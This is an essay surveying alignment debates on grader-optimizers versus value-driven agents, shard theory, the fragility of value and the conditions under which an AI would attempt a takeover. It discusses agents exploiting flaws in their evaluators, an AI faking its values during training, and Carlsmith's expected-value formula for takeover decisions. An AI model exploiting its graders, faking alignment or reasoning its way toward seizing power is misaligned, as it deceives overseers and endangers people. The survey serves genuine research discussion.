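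At first the two children behave alike. Then evaluation-child gets smarter and notices regularities in his mother's judgment. She has a crush on his gym teacher, and without realizing it she rates a plan slightly higher if it keeps him near the gym. So he works a little less and spends more time there. Later he studies her judgment deliberately and finds that if he writes a certain string of symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, his model of her gives a rating of 10 million, where good plans get an 8 or a 9. He has no reason to hesitate, because a high rating is all he ever wanted. Value-child might discover the same flaw, but he would have no use for it, since writing symbols on a blackboard isn't hard work.

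The optimizer's curse affects both children, because anyone who picks the best-looking plan will sometimes pick one they have overrated. These mistakes hurt value-child, but evaluation-child benefits from them, so as he becomes more intelligent, he uses more of that intelligence to find errors in his favour.

Turner thinks wanting high evaluations of one's diamond-making is a different goal from wanting diamonds, not a slightly inaccurate version of it. He imagines two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, and expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An AI that wanted high evaluations of its diamond-making would not, even though its goal might look just as close to the intended one.

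He also argues that the problem has little to do with how complicated the goal is. A superintelligent agent that wanted a high rating for petting dogs, planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses would exploit its grader too, if it could search over plans in the real world. If Turner is right, people found it hard to specify even a simple task, like Yudkowsky's strawberry on a plate, because they were looking for a rule that would hold up against a very intelligent attacker, not because value is complex. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

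Turner accepts one kind of exception. A grader that gives 1 to a single, fully described plan and 0 to every other plan can't be exploited, but whoever wrote it already knew what to do. His claim covers plans that people couldn't have specified themselves, which are the main reason to want a superintelligent planner.

### Values that steer the search

Turner's alternative draws on shard theory, an account of values he developed with the researcher Quintin Pope. In shard theory, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions, or "shards", each active only in some situations.

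Turner imagines someone whose love of candy consists of a few thousand small rules, built up by past rewards over a lifetime. One rule makes the person grab candy when they see it. Another makes getting candy a subgoal when they are hungry, their blood sugar is low and candy seems obtainable. A third makes them salivate if they hear the word "candy" while hungry. The person would still love candy if somebody deleted the third rule, or if a rule became active at a slightly different level of hunger or in response to "sweets" instead of "candy". But if somebody replaced the concept of candy with the concept of a flower in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry.

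On this view, nothing in a person's head assigns a number to every possible future, so it makes little sense to ask whether their love of candy is exactly right, or to try to maximize it. The love is real, but a search for whatever made the candy rules fire most strongly would probably find something bizarre that had little to do with candy. Ordinary life never puts the rules through such a search because, as Turner puts it, values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against".

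He describes value-child's first day at school with his new values. The boy's friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. The boy predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about games during maths, which conflicts with his wish to work hard. He looks for a cause he can control, identifies the conversation, asks a classmate about a homework question and walks away. He never searches through all possible mornings for the one he would rate as most hard-working.

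An agent that can reflect on its own thinking has a further protection, because it can predict that some ways of thinking would fool it. Suppose an AI that wants diamonds expects to make 100 of them if it chooses among three familiar plans. It also expects that if it searched a trillion strange plans, it would find one that it would rate at 10 million diamonds but that would produce none. The AI will choose among the three familiar plans. A grader-optimizer with the same expectations would choose the wide search, because it wants the rating of 10 million.

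This protection works only against errors that the agent can foresee, and Turner accepts that an agent with good values can still blunder. He agreed with a reader that value-child might learn that surgery can treat some brain conditions and ask a friend to operate on him to make him more hard-working. He added that one value can lead an agent to misjudge what serves another, as when someone with a taste for luxury justifies buying a golden laptop because it would stimulate the economy.

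In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* (2022), Turner extends the argument to training. He compares a training objective to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the behavior they ultimately want. Turner thinks human values formed in a similar way. The brain has circuits that reward things such as sugar, but activating those circuits isn't people's ultimate goal, and it isn't the goal of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends.

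Turner also describes a woman whose doctors placed an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. The current gave her intense pleasure, and she spent whole days pressing the button that delivered it, neglecting her family and her hygiene. The brain's reward system would therefore be a terrible objective to maximize, yet people who grow up with it often become kind. This is good evidence that decent values can develop without an exact objective, but weaker evidence that training would give an AI decent values, since humans also have brains that evolved for living with other humans.

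### Missing pieces and wrong concepts

Turner still thinks an AI's values matter. He writes that a superintelligence that cared about paperclips and not about people would kill everyone, and he told a reader that "if you give value-child bad values, he will kill you". He also thinks an AI's concern for people might be too weak to do them any good. Someone with a mild aversion to spiders might decide spiders are interesting and go to therapy to get rid of the aversion. An AI could similarly remove a weak concern for people.

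So Turner needs to distinguish imperfect values from bad ones, and Rohin Shah questioned whether Turner's argument does so. Shah reasoned from what an AI does, whatever its inner workings. Nearly all random plans achieve nothing, so an AI that achieves impressive things must be acting on very strongly selected plans. Anyone proposing a way to build such an AI must therefore explain why it would select plans for good outcomes and not for something slightly different. The risk is that a grader-optimizer tricks its grader, or that training gives an agent with its own values the wrong ones.

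Shah's example is "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. His mother doesn't get what she wanted, even though he isn't looking for errors in her judgment.

Turner replied that Shah's talk of selection was too vague and that it was necessary to look at how the agent makes decisions. A person might have a terrible value that took control only when they saw one particular QR code, and their life would probably go much the same without it. He thought many classic arguments that imperfect values lead to disaster assume a grader-optimizer, so they don't apply to other agents.

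Shah answered that training is unlikely to go wrong by deleting a rule from a correct value. People might reward an AI for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and it would later fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner had said that values do the optimizing and are not its target. Shah pointed out that, if so, wrong values would do the optimizing too.

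Shah seems to be right about this, and Turner's flower example supports him. A person who eats flowers has all the original rules, but the rules refer to the wrong thing. The candy example works because thousands of rules push in the same direction, so the others make up for the loss of one. Yudkowsky's examples in *Value is Fragile*, by contrast, remove a whole value, such as the dislike of endless repetition. If an AI had no rules against repetition, nothing would make up for them unless its other values happened to favour variety. So the fact that a value can survive losing one of its rules doesn't show that a set of values can survive losing a whole value.

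Turner's account gives less reason to worry about unwanted extra values. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, he writes that an AI that strongly valued both people and paperclips would protect people and make paperclips. Pursuing two values needn't take twice as much effort, just as someone who wants apples and bananas can buy both on one trip to the shop. He therefore thinks total failure is easier to prevent than the classic arguments suggest, as long as the AI cares about people in a meaningful way. But he also thinks total success is harder, because an AI will probably come to value some useful means, such as power, for their own sake.

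Shah also thought Turner was too pessimistic about graders, because a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent in question can't exploit its errors. Turner had argued that even a group of enhanced humans who spent 5,000 years judging a plan would be vulnerable, because some plan would contain material that impaired their minds. Wei Dai replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI assistants. If he still wasn't sure he could judge the plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it. Turner answered that this would work only if the whole procedure had no exploitable flaw.

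Another participant suggested that grader-optimizers must be riskier. Either kind of agent may have a goal that differs from what people want, but a grader-optimizer adds a second gap, between that goal and an evaluation of it. Shah replied that this depends on the size of the gaps, because two small ones can add up to less than one large one. He thought the difference between his present values and what he would value after ideal reflection was small enough to ignore. He worried instead about the gap between what he would rate highly and what he values, and he expected that methods for closing it would also help designers give an agent the right values directly. Shah did agree with Turner that most AI systems of the near future would probably have goals of their own instead of aiming at somebody's evaluation.

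### Is a value just another grader?

Steven Byrnes, who draws on how brains learn to study AI safety, doubted that values and graders are different kinds of thing. He thinks that human brains choose plans more or less by proposing and evaluating them. In his view, Turner was really objecting to a simple grader that nobody updates and that has to judge an enormous range of plans. Such a grader looks only at outcomes, so it can't mark a plan down for being sketchy. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion graded patterns and take a weighted average of their grades. It would still work if it lost a few patterns, just as a love of candy survives the loss of a few rules.

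Byrnes also asked whose errors Turner was counting. A programmer and an AI may both want diamonds but have different ideas of what a diamond is. The AI may then find a clever new way to make lots of what it considers diamonds. The programmer would see this plan as exploiting a loophole, but the AI sees no error in it and so has no reason to avoid it. Byrnes argued that the conflict between the AI and the programmer remains, and is only less visible because Turner's account leaves the programmer out.

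After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing. In December 2022 he added the clarification that a grader-optimizer is an agent whose main or only goal is the grader's output. By this definition, an agent that evaluates plans, however extensively, is not a grader-optimizer if the evaluations serve some other goal.

The clarification matters for Turner's sketch of a value-driven planner. The planner starts with a plan to do nothing, considers five possible changes at a time, and keeps the first one that increases the predicted number of diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no more improvements. So the planner contains an evaluator, and it can search quite hard even though it never considers many plans at once. A version that always took the best of its five changes would examine only 100 changes in 20 rounds, but it would settle on one of 5²⁰ possible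 combinations, or about 95 trillion. If the effects of the changes simply added up, this would be the highest-scoring combination.

Shah had similarly argued that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because something must have generated those plans. Shah thought an AI would be safer for a while if it considered only plans much like those people had already tried, but people would eventually want new kinds of plans, and the original problem would return. Another commenter compared human planning to image generators that combine a model of plausible pictures with a classifier that recognizes, say, cats. The combination produces pictures of cats, while searching for the picture that the classifier scores highest produces meaningless noise. A value-driven planner may likewise get much of its safety from starting with a stock of sensible ideas. If so, it has the strengths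 and weaknesses of a quantilizer, whose safety depends on its base distribution.

### How often do people fool themselves?

Dai had warned that an agent that gave up argmax would lose to one that kept it, and Turner had replied that considering every plan is wasteful. Dai then asked whether a more modest search is safe. Turner's main example of the kind of agent he describes is people, who consider only a few plans at a time, but people regularly fall for scams, join cults and invent crazy ideologies.

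Turner replied that most of these cases involve an adversary, someone who designed an idea to win people over, and that an agent only trying to deal with the world sensibly would meet far fewer such ideas. Dai countered that many strange religions and philosophies seem to come from people who were honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner said this had made him think dangerous thoughts are more common than he had assumed, but he didn't think it affected his case against brute-force search and grader-optimizers.

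Dai suspected that the problem would get worse as AI became more capable. To be as competent as human society, an AI would have to do about as much thinking, and society's thinking often goes wrong. Suppose one in a million ideas is both seductive and disastrous. A person who considers three new ideas a day would meet one about every 900 years, while an AI that considers a billion a day would meet a thousand daily. To stay safe, the AI would have to recognize almost all of them, including kinds no human has encountered. It does not want to be fooled, which is a real advantage over evaluation-child, but that may not be enough.

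Dai also pointed out that people who fund charitable projects receive many proposals, some designed to impress. Funders still make grants, but they try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner answered that funders can't choose who applies to them, whereas someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with applicants who care only about impressing the funders. This is a good reason to prefer value-child if both children are equally easy to produce. If designers can't reliably produce value-child, they may have to make evaluations harder to fool, as funders do.

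### What happens when the agent reflects?

The agents in Turner's account have scattered values that apply in different situations. A very capable AI could examine these values, change them, and build successors. Turner imagines Soares objecting that becoming smarter means considering more options, so the optimizer's curse would return. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that left it deluded, because it would then make fewer diamonds. His imagined Soares replies that the AI would then have its own alignment problem, since it would need to make sure that its successors share its values. Turner agrees, but thinks the AI would have advantages that human designers lack.

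*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner's account of how training might produce such an AI, depends on this answer. In the story, the AI comes to value diamonds early in training and still values them when it becomes reflective enough to prevent unwanted changes to its values. It then takes over the world and makes a huge number of diamonds. In a December 2022 note, Turner stressed that this AI isn't a diamond maximizer. He wrote that getting an agent to settle on optimizing one familiar quantity seemed "extremely hard and anti-natural".

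*contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* objects that only some of the AI's shards would concern diamonds, and that Turner had given no reason to think reflection would favour those shards. In reply, Turner pointed to the parts of his story where the AI guards against value drift and its values bargain with each other.

Such a bargain might produce something like a utility function. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, Turner suggests that human-friendly values could get half the weight in a "reflective utility function" and a power-seeking value could still be more than half satisfied. But a large weight doesn't guarantee a large share of resources. Suppose an AI gives paperclips 51% of the weight and people 49%, resources serve either goal equally well, and neither has diminishing returns. The AI will spend everything on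 paperclips, just as the recommendation system could put everything into revenue. If reflection turns scattered values into a single function, it may bring back the problems Turner hoped to avoid.

Ngo thinks that reflection may also change what an agent's values are about. His *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to see its earlier values as examples of a simpler and broader value. For instance, someone who cares about the people around them might become a utilitarian and want the greatest total wellbeing everywhere. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for an AI to acquire a far-reaching misaligned goal that would give it a reason to take over. A slightly wrong value might do little harm in a few familiar situations but a great deal once the agent has extended it to the whole world.

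In a later discussion, Ngo complained that supporters of shard theory were so determined to reject the utility maximizer that they had neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards. Turner agreed that this was a substantial gap in the theory. He said he had got stuck and burned out, and had decided to test the basic ideas by experiment before developing the theory further. With two students, he studied a neural network trained to find cheese in mazes, and concluded that it had several goals, each active in different situations. That result supports his picture of how values start out, but it can't settle what happens to them under reflection, because a maze-solving network doesn't reflect.

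Many language models now write out their reasoning, which has given people more to argue about. In a forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant wrote that shard theory describes current models fairly well, since they aren't maximizers and don't aim at reward. But the same participant expected more intelligent and reflective models to become maximizers by default, and saw nothing in the theory to rule this out. The discussion opened by listing nine claims that make up shard theory, including that "agentic shards will seize power". Another participant had long thought this an objection to the theory, and was unsure what to make of seeing it listed as part of the theory.

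Byrnes returned to the question in *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025). He distinguishes preferences about how the world ends up, which he calls consequentialist, from preferences that also depend on what happens along the way, such as wanting to be a good friend. He expects a superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences, because they make an agent effective, but he sees no convincing reason why they should displace all the others.

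Some people expect competition to eliminate any AI that isn't purely consequentialist. Byrnes replies that the first superintelligence could prevent rivals from ever appearing without being a pure consequentialist. The mathematician John von Neumann wasn't one, and Byrnes thinks the equivalent of a million very fast, telepathic von Neumanns could do that. Others expect an AI to discard its non-consequentialist preferences when it reflects on them. Byrnes thinks they often imagine optimization as an outside force acting on the AI, when the AI will optimize only what it wants to optimize. He thinks they also imagine those preferences as rules that the AI resents and tries to get around, but someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend will put all their intelligence into being one.

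A commenter replied that some preferences need an extra mechanism to survive in an agent's successors. An AI that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants the same, but an AI that merely dislikes committing murder has no particular reason to pass on that dislike. Similarly, someone who finds insects disgusting may be happy for another person to pick them up, and might choose to lose the disgust if it got in the way. Value-child has the same problem if all he wants is to work hard himself, since he then has little reason to build a hard-working successor.

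Byrnes answered that an agent can also want the world to keep some property continuously, and that this preference would carry over to its successors. For example, an AI that wants a person to have power eventually might lock them up somewhere safe while it gathers power on their behalf. An AI that wants the person to keep power throughout would presumably let them correct it. The commenter agreed that such goals would carry over, but would still call them consequentialist. The two therefore disagree less than they seemed to, since both think that an AI could keep goals that are about more than the distant future, though goals that concern only the AI's own conduct are less secure.

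Byrnes is still not optimistic. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts that future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, as he thinks brains do, and that by default it will treat people as things to manipulate. He takes the argument that training itself favours ruthless consequentialists more seriously than the arguments from competition and reflection. His reason is that the usual reward functions depend only on an AI's behaviour, so an AI that misbehaves without getting caught can earn the same reward as one that behaves well. He thinks better reward functions probably exist, but that nobody yet knows how to write one.

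If designers could overcome that problem, Byrnes thinks they would have more room for error than Yudkowsky allows. An AI that decides the fate of the universe forever by its own preferences needs to have exactly the right ones. But an AI might instead want to give people time to reflect at length and then defer to their decision, or to hand its power to some person or institution. Its own idea of a good future would then not have to be exact, though Byrnes acknowledges that a handover could still end very badly, for example in a permanent dictatorship.

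## How far can an AI's values differ from ours before the result is catastrophic?

An AI that hands its power to someone else, as Byrnes suggested, may not need an exact idea of a good future. An AI that keeps its power and acts on its own idea needs a more accurate idea, though perhaps not a perfect one. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has doubted since 2019 that small errors in an AI's values would be fatal. Her best-known argument compares human values with human faces.

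### A face without a nose

Faces are complicated, but Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that programs that learn from photographs rarely make mistakes like leaving out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. She shows eight unselected portraits from a website of computer-generated faces and reports that almost none of the site's faces has an odd shape. She once saw a face made of "neon green goo", but she expects that developers could make such failures very rare.

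Grace thinks somebody writing a list of human values from memory might leave out a major one, such as boredom. In 2009, when Yudkowsky wrote *Value is Fragile*, a written list seemed closer to the plan for giving an AI its values. A system that learned values from many examples would be more likely to get them all slightly wrong than to miss one entirely. Yudkowsky's examples each remove some part of human values completely, and Grace thinks we can learn little from them about smaller errors. She also can't think of a slight error that would be a disaster. For example, she doubts that an AI would ruin the future by having a slightly different concept of justice or caring a little more about satisfaction relative to joy.

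Soares replied that he would take notice when the image a model considers *maximally* facelike looks human. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximizer would search for the image with the highest face score, which tends to turn up noise. Similarly, the essays a language model ordinarily writes are nothing like the essay it considers most probable. According to one participant in the discussion, that essay is one word long, or, if you correct for length, the same word repeated until the model runs out of room.

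According to a defender of Grace, she had argued that learned models don't leave out anything important. The defender objected that Soares had instead answered a claim she never made, that nobody could find an image that fools these models.

Both sides seem to be right. The generated faces Grace cites are good evidence that a program can learn a complicated concept without losing a whole component, the failure in Yudkowsky's examples. But a learned model accurate enough to produce typical examples can still fail when something searches for whatever it scores highest, so the search contributes at least as much to the failure as the model's errors do.

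The remaining problem is how to do better than typical. People want powerful AIs to do things that no human has done, and another participant argued that going beyond human performance takes something like reinforcement learning, which does tend to exploit mistakes in the score. This could happen, for example, if people stop labelling the AI's behaviour. The part of the system that judges behaviour would then stop learning, and the part that acts could find behaviour that fools it.

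Grace also describes a case in which the comparison with faces would fail. An AI might realize that it is in training and pretend to have the values its trainers want, so that it can pursue its own values later. Its own values could be almost anything, since training would no longer push them towards the intended ones.

### How small is a small error?

Grace argues that human values are a region, not a point. Different people would probably have somewhat different values even after unlimited reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell inside this region, letting it decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other human decide. A larger region around this one contains values that incentives can keep in check. Even particularly evil people usually don't do anything too terrible, because it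 wouldn't be in their interests. Grace expects this larger region to be smaller for very capable AIs. She concludes that an argument for doom has to show that an AI's values won't be close enough, not just that they won't be perfect.

To judge how close an AI's values are to ours, we need a way to measure the distance between them. In the discussion of Grace's first version of the argument, John Wentworth pointed out that nobody knows which measure to use. Two descriptions of value that seem similar to a person may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world. Shah replied that machine learning is good at finding measures of similarity, and has done so for images and speech, where simple rules fail. Wentworth doubted that anyone could check whether a learned measure matched the human one. He compared the problem to designing the world's largest bridge, where no engineer would go ahead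 just because earlier bridges had stayed up. They were partly addressing different questions, because Shah was predicting what would happen and Wentworth wanted a guarantee.

For one measure of distance, there is a guarantee. Suppose the AI's score u′ never differs from the true value u by more than ε in any possible world. Let x be the world with the highest score and y the world that is really best. Then:

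u(x) ≥ u′(x) − ε ≥ u′(y) − ε ≥ u(y) − 2ε

If true values run from 0 to 1 and an AI's score for every world is off by at most ε = 0.01, even a perfect maximizer will choose a world within 0.02 of the best one. A commenter on Carlsmith's work used this result to argue that the danger comes from how a score generalizes, not from its being approximate. A score that is nearly right in familiar worlds can still be very wrong in unfamiliar ones.

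A small average error does not rule out catastrophe, since Cross and colleagues proved that a score can agree with people almost everywhere and still be catastrophic. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?*, a summary of their paper, they accept that limiting the error in every possible world would rule out the most severe catastrophes. But they doubt that any training method could guarantee such a limit, because a change in a small set of possible worlds can break it.

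They also explain why it is hard to say how likely a catastrophic score is. One could assume that training favours simple functions, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes the function. That length depends on the programming language, so one can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes by choosing a suitable language.

Some values are much more forgiving. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of values that behave like a convex loss function, which is shaped like a bowl with the ideal world at the bottom. Wentworth sketched something similar, in which the loss depends on the direction of the error. If the AI's ideal world differs from people's by a distance dᵢ in direction i, people lose about

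½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

where λᵢ is larger for things people care about more. An error of 0.1 costs people 0.5 if λ is 100, but only 0.0005 if λ is 0.1. An AI that was wrong only about the best colour for buses would do almost no harm, however hard it optimized. The formula works only near the ideal, so it doesn't cover an AI that wants a completely different kind of world.

Turner reviewed the discussion and concluded that people were debating an underspecified question. He argued that fragility measures how sensitive the future is to a particular kind of error in a particular kind of system. The same flawed account of human values might be disastrous in a maximizer and fairly harmless in a quantilizer, so people who imagine different systems will disagree about fragility even if they agree about human values.

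### Two agents and an extreme future

In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to separate several claims that people call fragility. He defines it as the claim that if two agents' values still differ slightly after both have reflected, each should expect to find almost no value in a future optimized very hard for the other's values. He also considers a version without reflection. An AI that fills the universe with paperclips does the same damage to people even if it would have preferred staples after more thought.

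Whether people would converge on the same values if they reflected is a separate question from whether small differences in values would be catastrophic. People might all converge even though any remaining difference would have been fatal, or they might keep disagreeing but want futures that they would all find good. They have reason to dread each other's ideal futures only if they fail to converge and values are also fragile. Carlsmith's best guess is that slightly different versions of the same person would often end up with the same values.

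Carlsmith explains the main theoretical argument for fragility in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). According to this argument, two sets of values can agree about ordinary options and disagree about extreme ones. An AI that chooses among ordinary options will usually pick something people like, but one that searches a vast space for the option it values most will go beyond the options on which its values and ours agree. People should then expect the world it picks to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little to them.

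Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. Kwa and colleagues' work on reward models partly answers this by showing that much depends on whether the score's errors have heavy tails.

Fragility also fails for some pairs of values. Someone who wants there to be at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a paperclip maximizer's universe, though a universe with only one paperclip would be very bad by the maximizer's standards. A person who cares mainly about preventing suffering might not mind a universe of paperclips or rocks. An agent that cares somewhat about how things go by another agent's standards may use some of its resources to satisfy those standards.

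Even if value is fragile, this matters in practice only if real agents optimize to an extreme. Carlsmith thinks the paperclip maximizer makes extreme optimization seem more natural than it is, because the example assumes an agent that has only one goal, cares about every time and place equally, and always values more resources just as much as those it already has. An AI might instead get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources, and need whole galaxies only for the last 1%. Carlsmith also does not think that coherence arguments justify much confidence that all sophisticated agents will become utility maximizers.

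The future in the example also seems bad because it is repetitive, but variety alone wouldn't make it good. Few people would want a universe full of the digits of pi, even though those digits never settle into a repeating pattern.

Grace gives an economic reason to expect AIs that pursue goals less zealously than maximizers do. If powerful maximizers with slightly wrong goals cause disasters, weaker ones should cause smaller problems for their owners, who would then prefer less zealous AIs. Employers similarly often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace accepts that owners would still choose more zeal than is good for society, because other people would suffer some of the harm.

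She also questions whether an AI that corrects its own inconsistencies must become more like a maximizer. In her example, an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and changes their value to match pears. Its preferences still run in a circle, because it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples.

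Very different values can conflict without extreme optimization. Even a fairly relaxed pursuit of paperclips produces little that people value, and people make few paperclips while pursuing their own goals. But Carlsmith points out that wanting paperclips is far more than a slight departure from human values, so it is a poor test of fragility. A more relevant case is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, as developers often train AIs to be, but has a slightly distorted idea of what those words mean.

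An AI with a flawed concept of honesty might think it honest to leave out a fact that would upset someone. In most conversations it would act just like an AI with the right concept, and people would notice only an occasional lapse. The same error could do far more damage if the AI controlled what everyone learned and worked relentlessly to make its version of honesty universal.

Carlsmith concludes that values this similar lead to very different results only under some degree of extreme optimization. He considers it an open question how much optimization that takes, and for which differences in values.

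### Would people ruin the future for one another?

The argument about extreme options isn't specific to AI, and in *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether it also applies to people. Yudkowsky suggests that a future of one endlessly repeated experience, or of pleasant illusions, would be worth almost nothing. Some of Carlsmith's friends have moral views that would lead them to approve of such futures. If they still held those views after reflection, they would be something like paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

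Small differences within a moral theory could have the same effect. Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible often agree in everyday life with those who want only to reduce suffering. Given unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Even people who agreed on maximizing pleasure could disagree about which pleasure was best, and each might consider the others' universe a waste. Selfish people differ in a simpler way, since Bob wants good things for himself and Sally wants them for herself.

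Soares predicts that the first human-made minds will be a tangle of makeshift parts, and that their final goals will depend on exactly how they resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith observes that this is a fair description of human minds too.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) treats differences among human values as a danger in their own right. A utilitarian and a Christian might work together against poverty today. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient pleasure-producing systems, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a terrible loss, and AI could give one of them the power to bring theirs about. The page also gives the main counterargument, that people might largely agree after extensive reflection.

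Taken to its limit, this reasoning would lead each person to distrust everyone else and even their own future self, because falling in love or reading a book might change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would produce a future far better than paperclips.

Ordinary experience can't show whether human values are fragile under extreme optimization. Nobody has seen one person's ideal universe, and people with different values live together tolerably well partly because laws, checks and balances, and the limits of their own power keep any of them from imposing their ideal on everyone else. So if the fragility argument implies that a kind neighbour's ideal universe is no better than a universe of paperclips, the apparent absurdity of that conclusion doesn't refute the argument.

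Humans also differ slightly in their values, which creates a difficulty for people who use fragility to argue that AI is especially dangerous. If those differences would be fatal, then giving anyone unlimited power to optimize the future is dangerous, and a slightly misaligned AI is just one example. If they would not be fatal, some small differences in values are safe, and people making the argument have to explain why an AI's errors would be worse. Its errors might be larger or of an unusual kind, but that is a claim about what training produces and doesn't follow from fragility.

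In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes finds some reassurance in comparing AIs with humans. He reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, AIs that are sufficiently like humans probably can too, and if humans can't, there is no hope either way. Such AIs would still need kind motives, and Byrnes considers writing code that would produce them an unsolved problem.

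Carlsmith suggests that alignment is partly a problem of the balance of power, but he warns that having many AIs wouldn't be enough to solve it. If one AI maximized staples, another paperclips and a third thumbtacks, they might divide the universe among themselves and leave nothing for people.

A commenter replied that adding powerful agents with different values to the world isn't always bad for those already there. If it were, population growth would be bad for everybody, since each new person has their own values and reduces everyone else's share of power. The commenter thought people were probably better off in a world of 8 billion than in one of 800 million. A similar comment elsewhere described a selfish person whose possessions the rest of humanity could easily take, but generally doesn't because of laws and moral norms.

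These examples show that people can do well among much more powerful agents who don't share their values, but not that they would do well among AIs. A larger population brings more trading partners and inventors, and those people have reasons to keep the laws that protect everyone. But Yudkowsky expects misaligned AIs to be so much more capable than humans that we would have nothing to offer them. The commenter on population growth also accepted that things could go badly if AIs were warlike or united against humans.

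### Does fragility give an AI a reason to take over?

Carlsmith distinguishes whether an AI would try to take over the world from what it would do with the world afterward. Yudkowsky's argument in *Value is Fragile* is mostly about the latter. If an AI already controls everything and optimizes to an extreme, the fragility of value is a reason to expect that people would find the future it creates nearly worthless.

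An AI's decision to attempt a takeover depends on other things. Carlsmith lists how much the AI would value success, how good its best peaceful alternative is, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how much it would dislike the steps along the way. Leaving those steps aside, an AI that maximized expected value would attempt a takeover if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

where p is the chance of success, S is the value of succeeding, F is the value of failing and B is the value of the best peaceful alternative. All three values are by the AI's own standards.

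Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and a future run by humans at B. It will attempt a takeover if its chance of success, p, is greater than B. If the AI has nearly human values, B might be 0.99, but it would still attempt a takeover if it were 99.9% sure to succeed. When takeover is this easy, even a tiny gain is enough, so the argument doesn't depend on values being fragile.

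Carlsmith notes that the same reasoning could apply to an AI with excellent values, or even perfect ones. Yudkowsky has described one approach to alignment as building a "Sovereign" that wants exactly what people would want after reflection and would run the galaxies without letting anyone stop it. That AI would also have taken over, though the result might be wonderful. An AI might refuse power that was easy to take, but only if it objected to takeovers as such, perhaps because it cared about fairness or legitimacy.

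If takeover is difficult, fragility can matter a great deal. An AI with a 30% chance of success has no reason to try if the peaceful alternative is worth 99% as much to it as a successful takeover. But the AI's values may be fragile too. If humans used advanced technology to optimize the future for their own values, an AI with slightly different values might find the result nearly worthless. If the peaceful alternative were worth only 1% as much to it as a successful takeover, the AI would attempt a takeover with even a 2% chance of success.

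Carlsmith finds it a little strange to imagine an AI thinking so philosophically, though he expects a sufficiently intelligent one to recognize that values are fragile, if they are. The incentive to take over could also be much weaker than the example suggests. An AI that cares only about the next few years has little reason to worry about what humans will do with the galaxies. If ten AIs had to cooperate to take over, each might get only a tenth of the gains.

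People could also make not taking over more attractive to an AI. Carlsmith suggests credible promises to share power, and institutions that would leave AIs reasonably satisfied without a takeover. How well this works depends on how much an AI values additional resources. Suppose people promise it 1% of all resources. If its satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources, the promise is worth only 1% as much to it as having everything, and hardly changes its decision. If that 1% gives it 99% of what it wants, it would prefer a takeover only if success were nearly certain.

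*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should look for bargains of this kind. For example, if an AI has learned to want high scores from a grader, developers could give it those scores using very few resources. They would do so only as long as they hadn't caught it behaving dangerously, and only if the scores didn't make it much less useful or more ambitious.

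If no AI can take over suddenly, people may have time to correct their mistakes. Grace argued in 2019 that the outcome then depends on whether people can correct AIs faster than AIs gain influence. Many people, companies and political processes already have aims that conflict with the general good, and laws and social pressure restrain them imperfectly. She thought it unclear whether imperfect AIs would make this worse, and suggested that any remaining errors might still leave people with a wonderful future, if not the best possible one.

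Dai was more worried. He thought the arrival of advanced AI might be humanity's last good chance to get its values right, so any remaining errors could be permanent. MacAskill similarly argues that a future could avoid extinction and AI takeover but still fall far short of what was possible. That loss could be enormous, though people in that future might not regard it as a catastrophe.

### AIs that don't need perfect values

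Carlsmith's later essays respond partly to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs will have alien motives and that this will be fatal. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that alien motives would be a serious problem in an AI that optimized extremely hard for long-term goals. He adds that human-like motives with small flaws could be a problem there too. But he doesn't think people need to build such an AI, because they could instead build AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, even if their underlying motives are quite unlike a human's. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make later ones safe.

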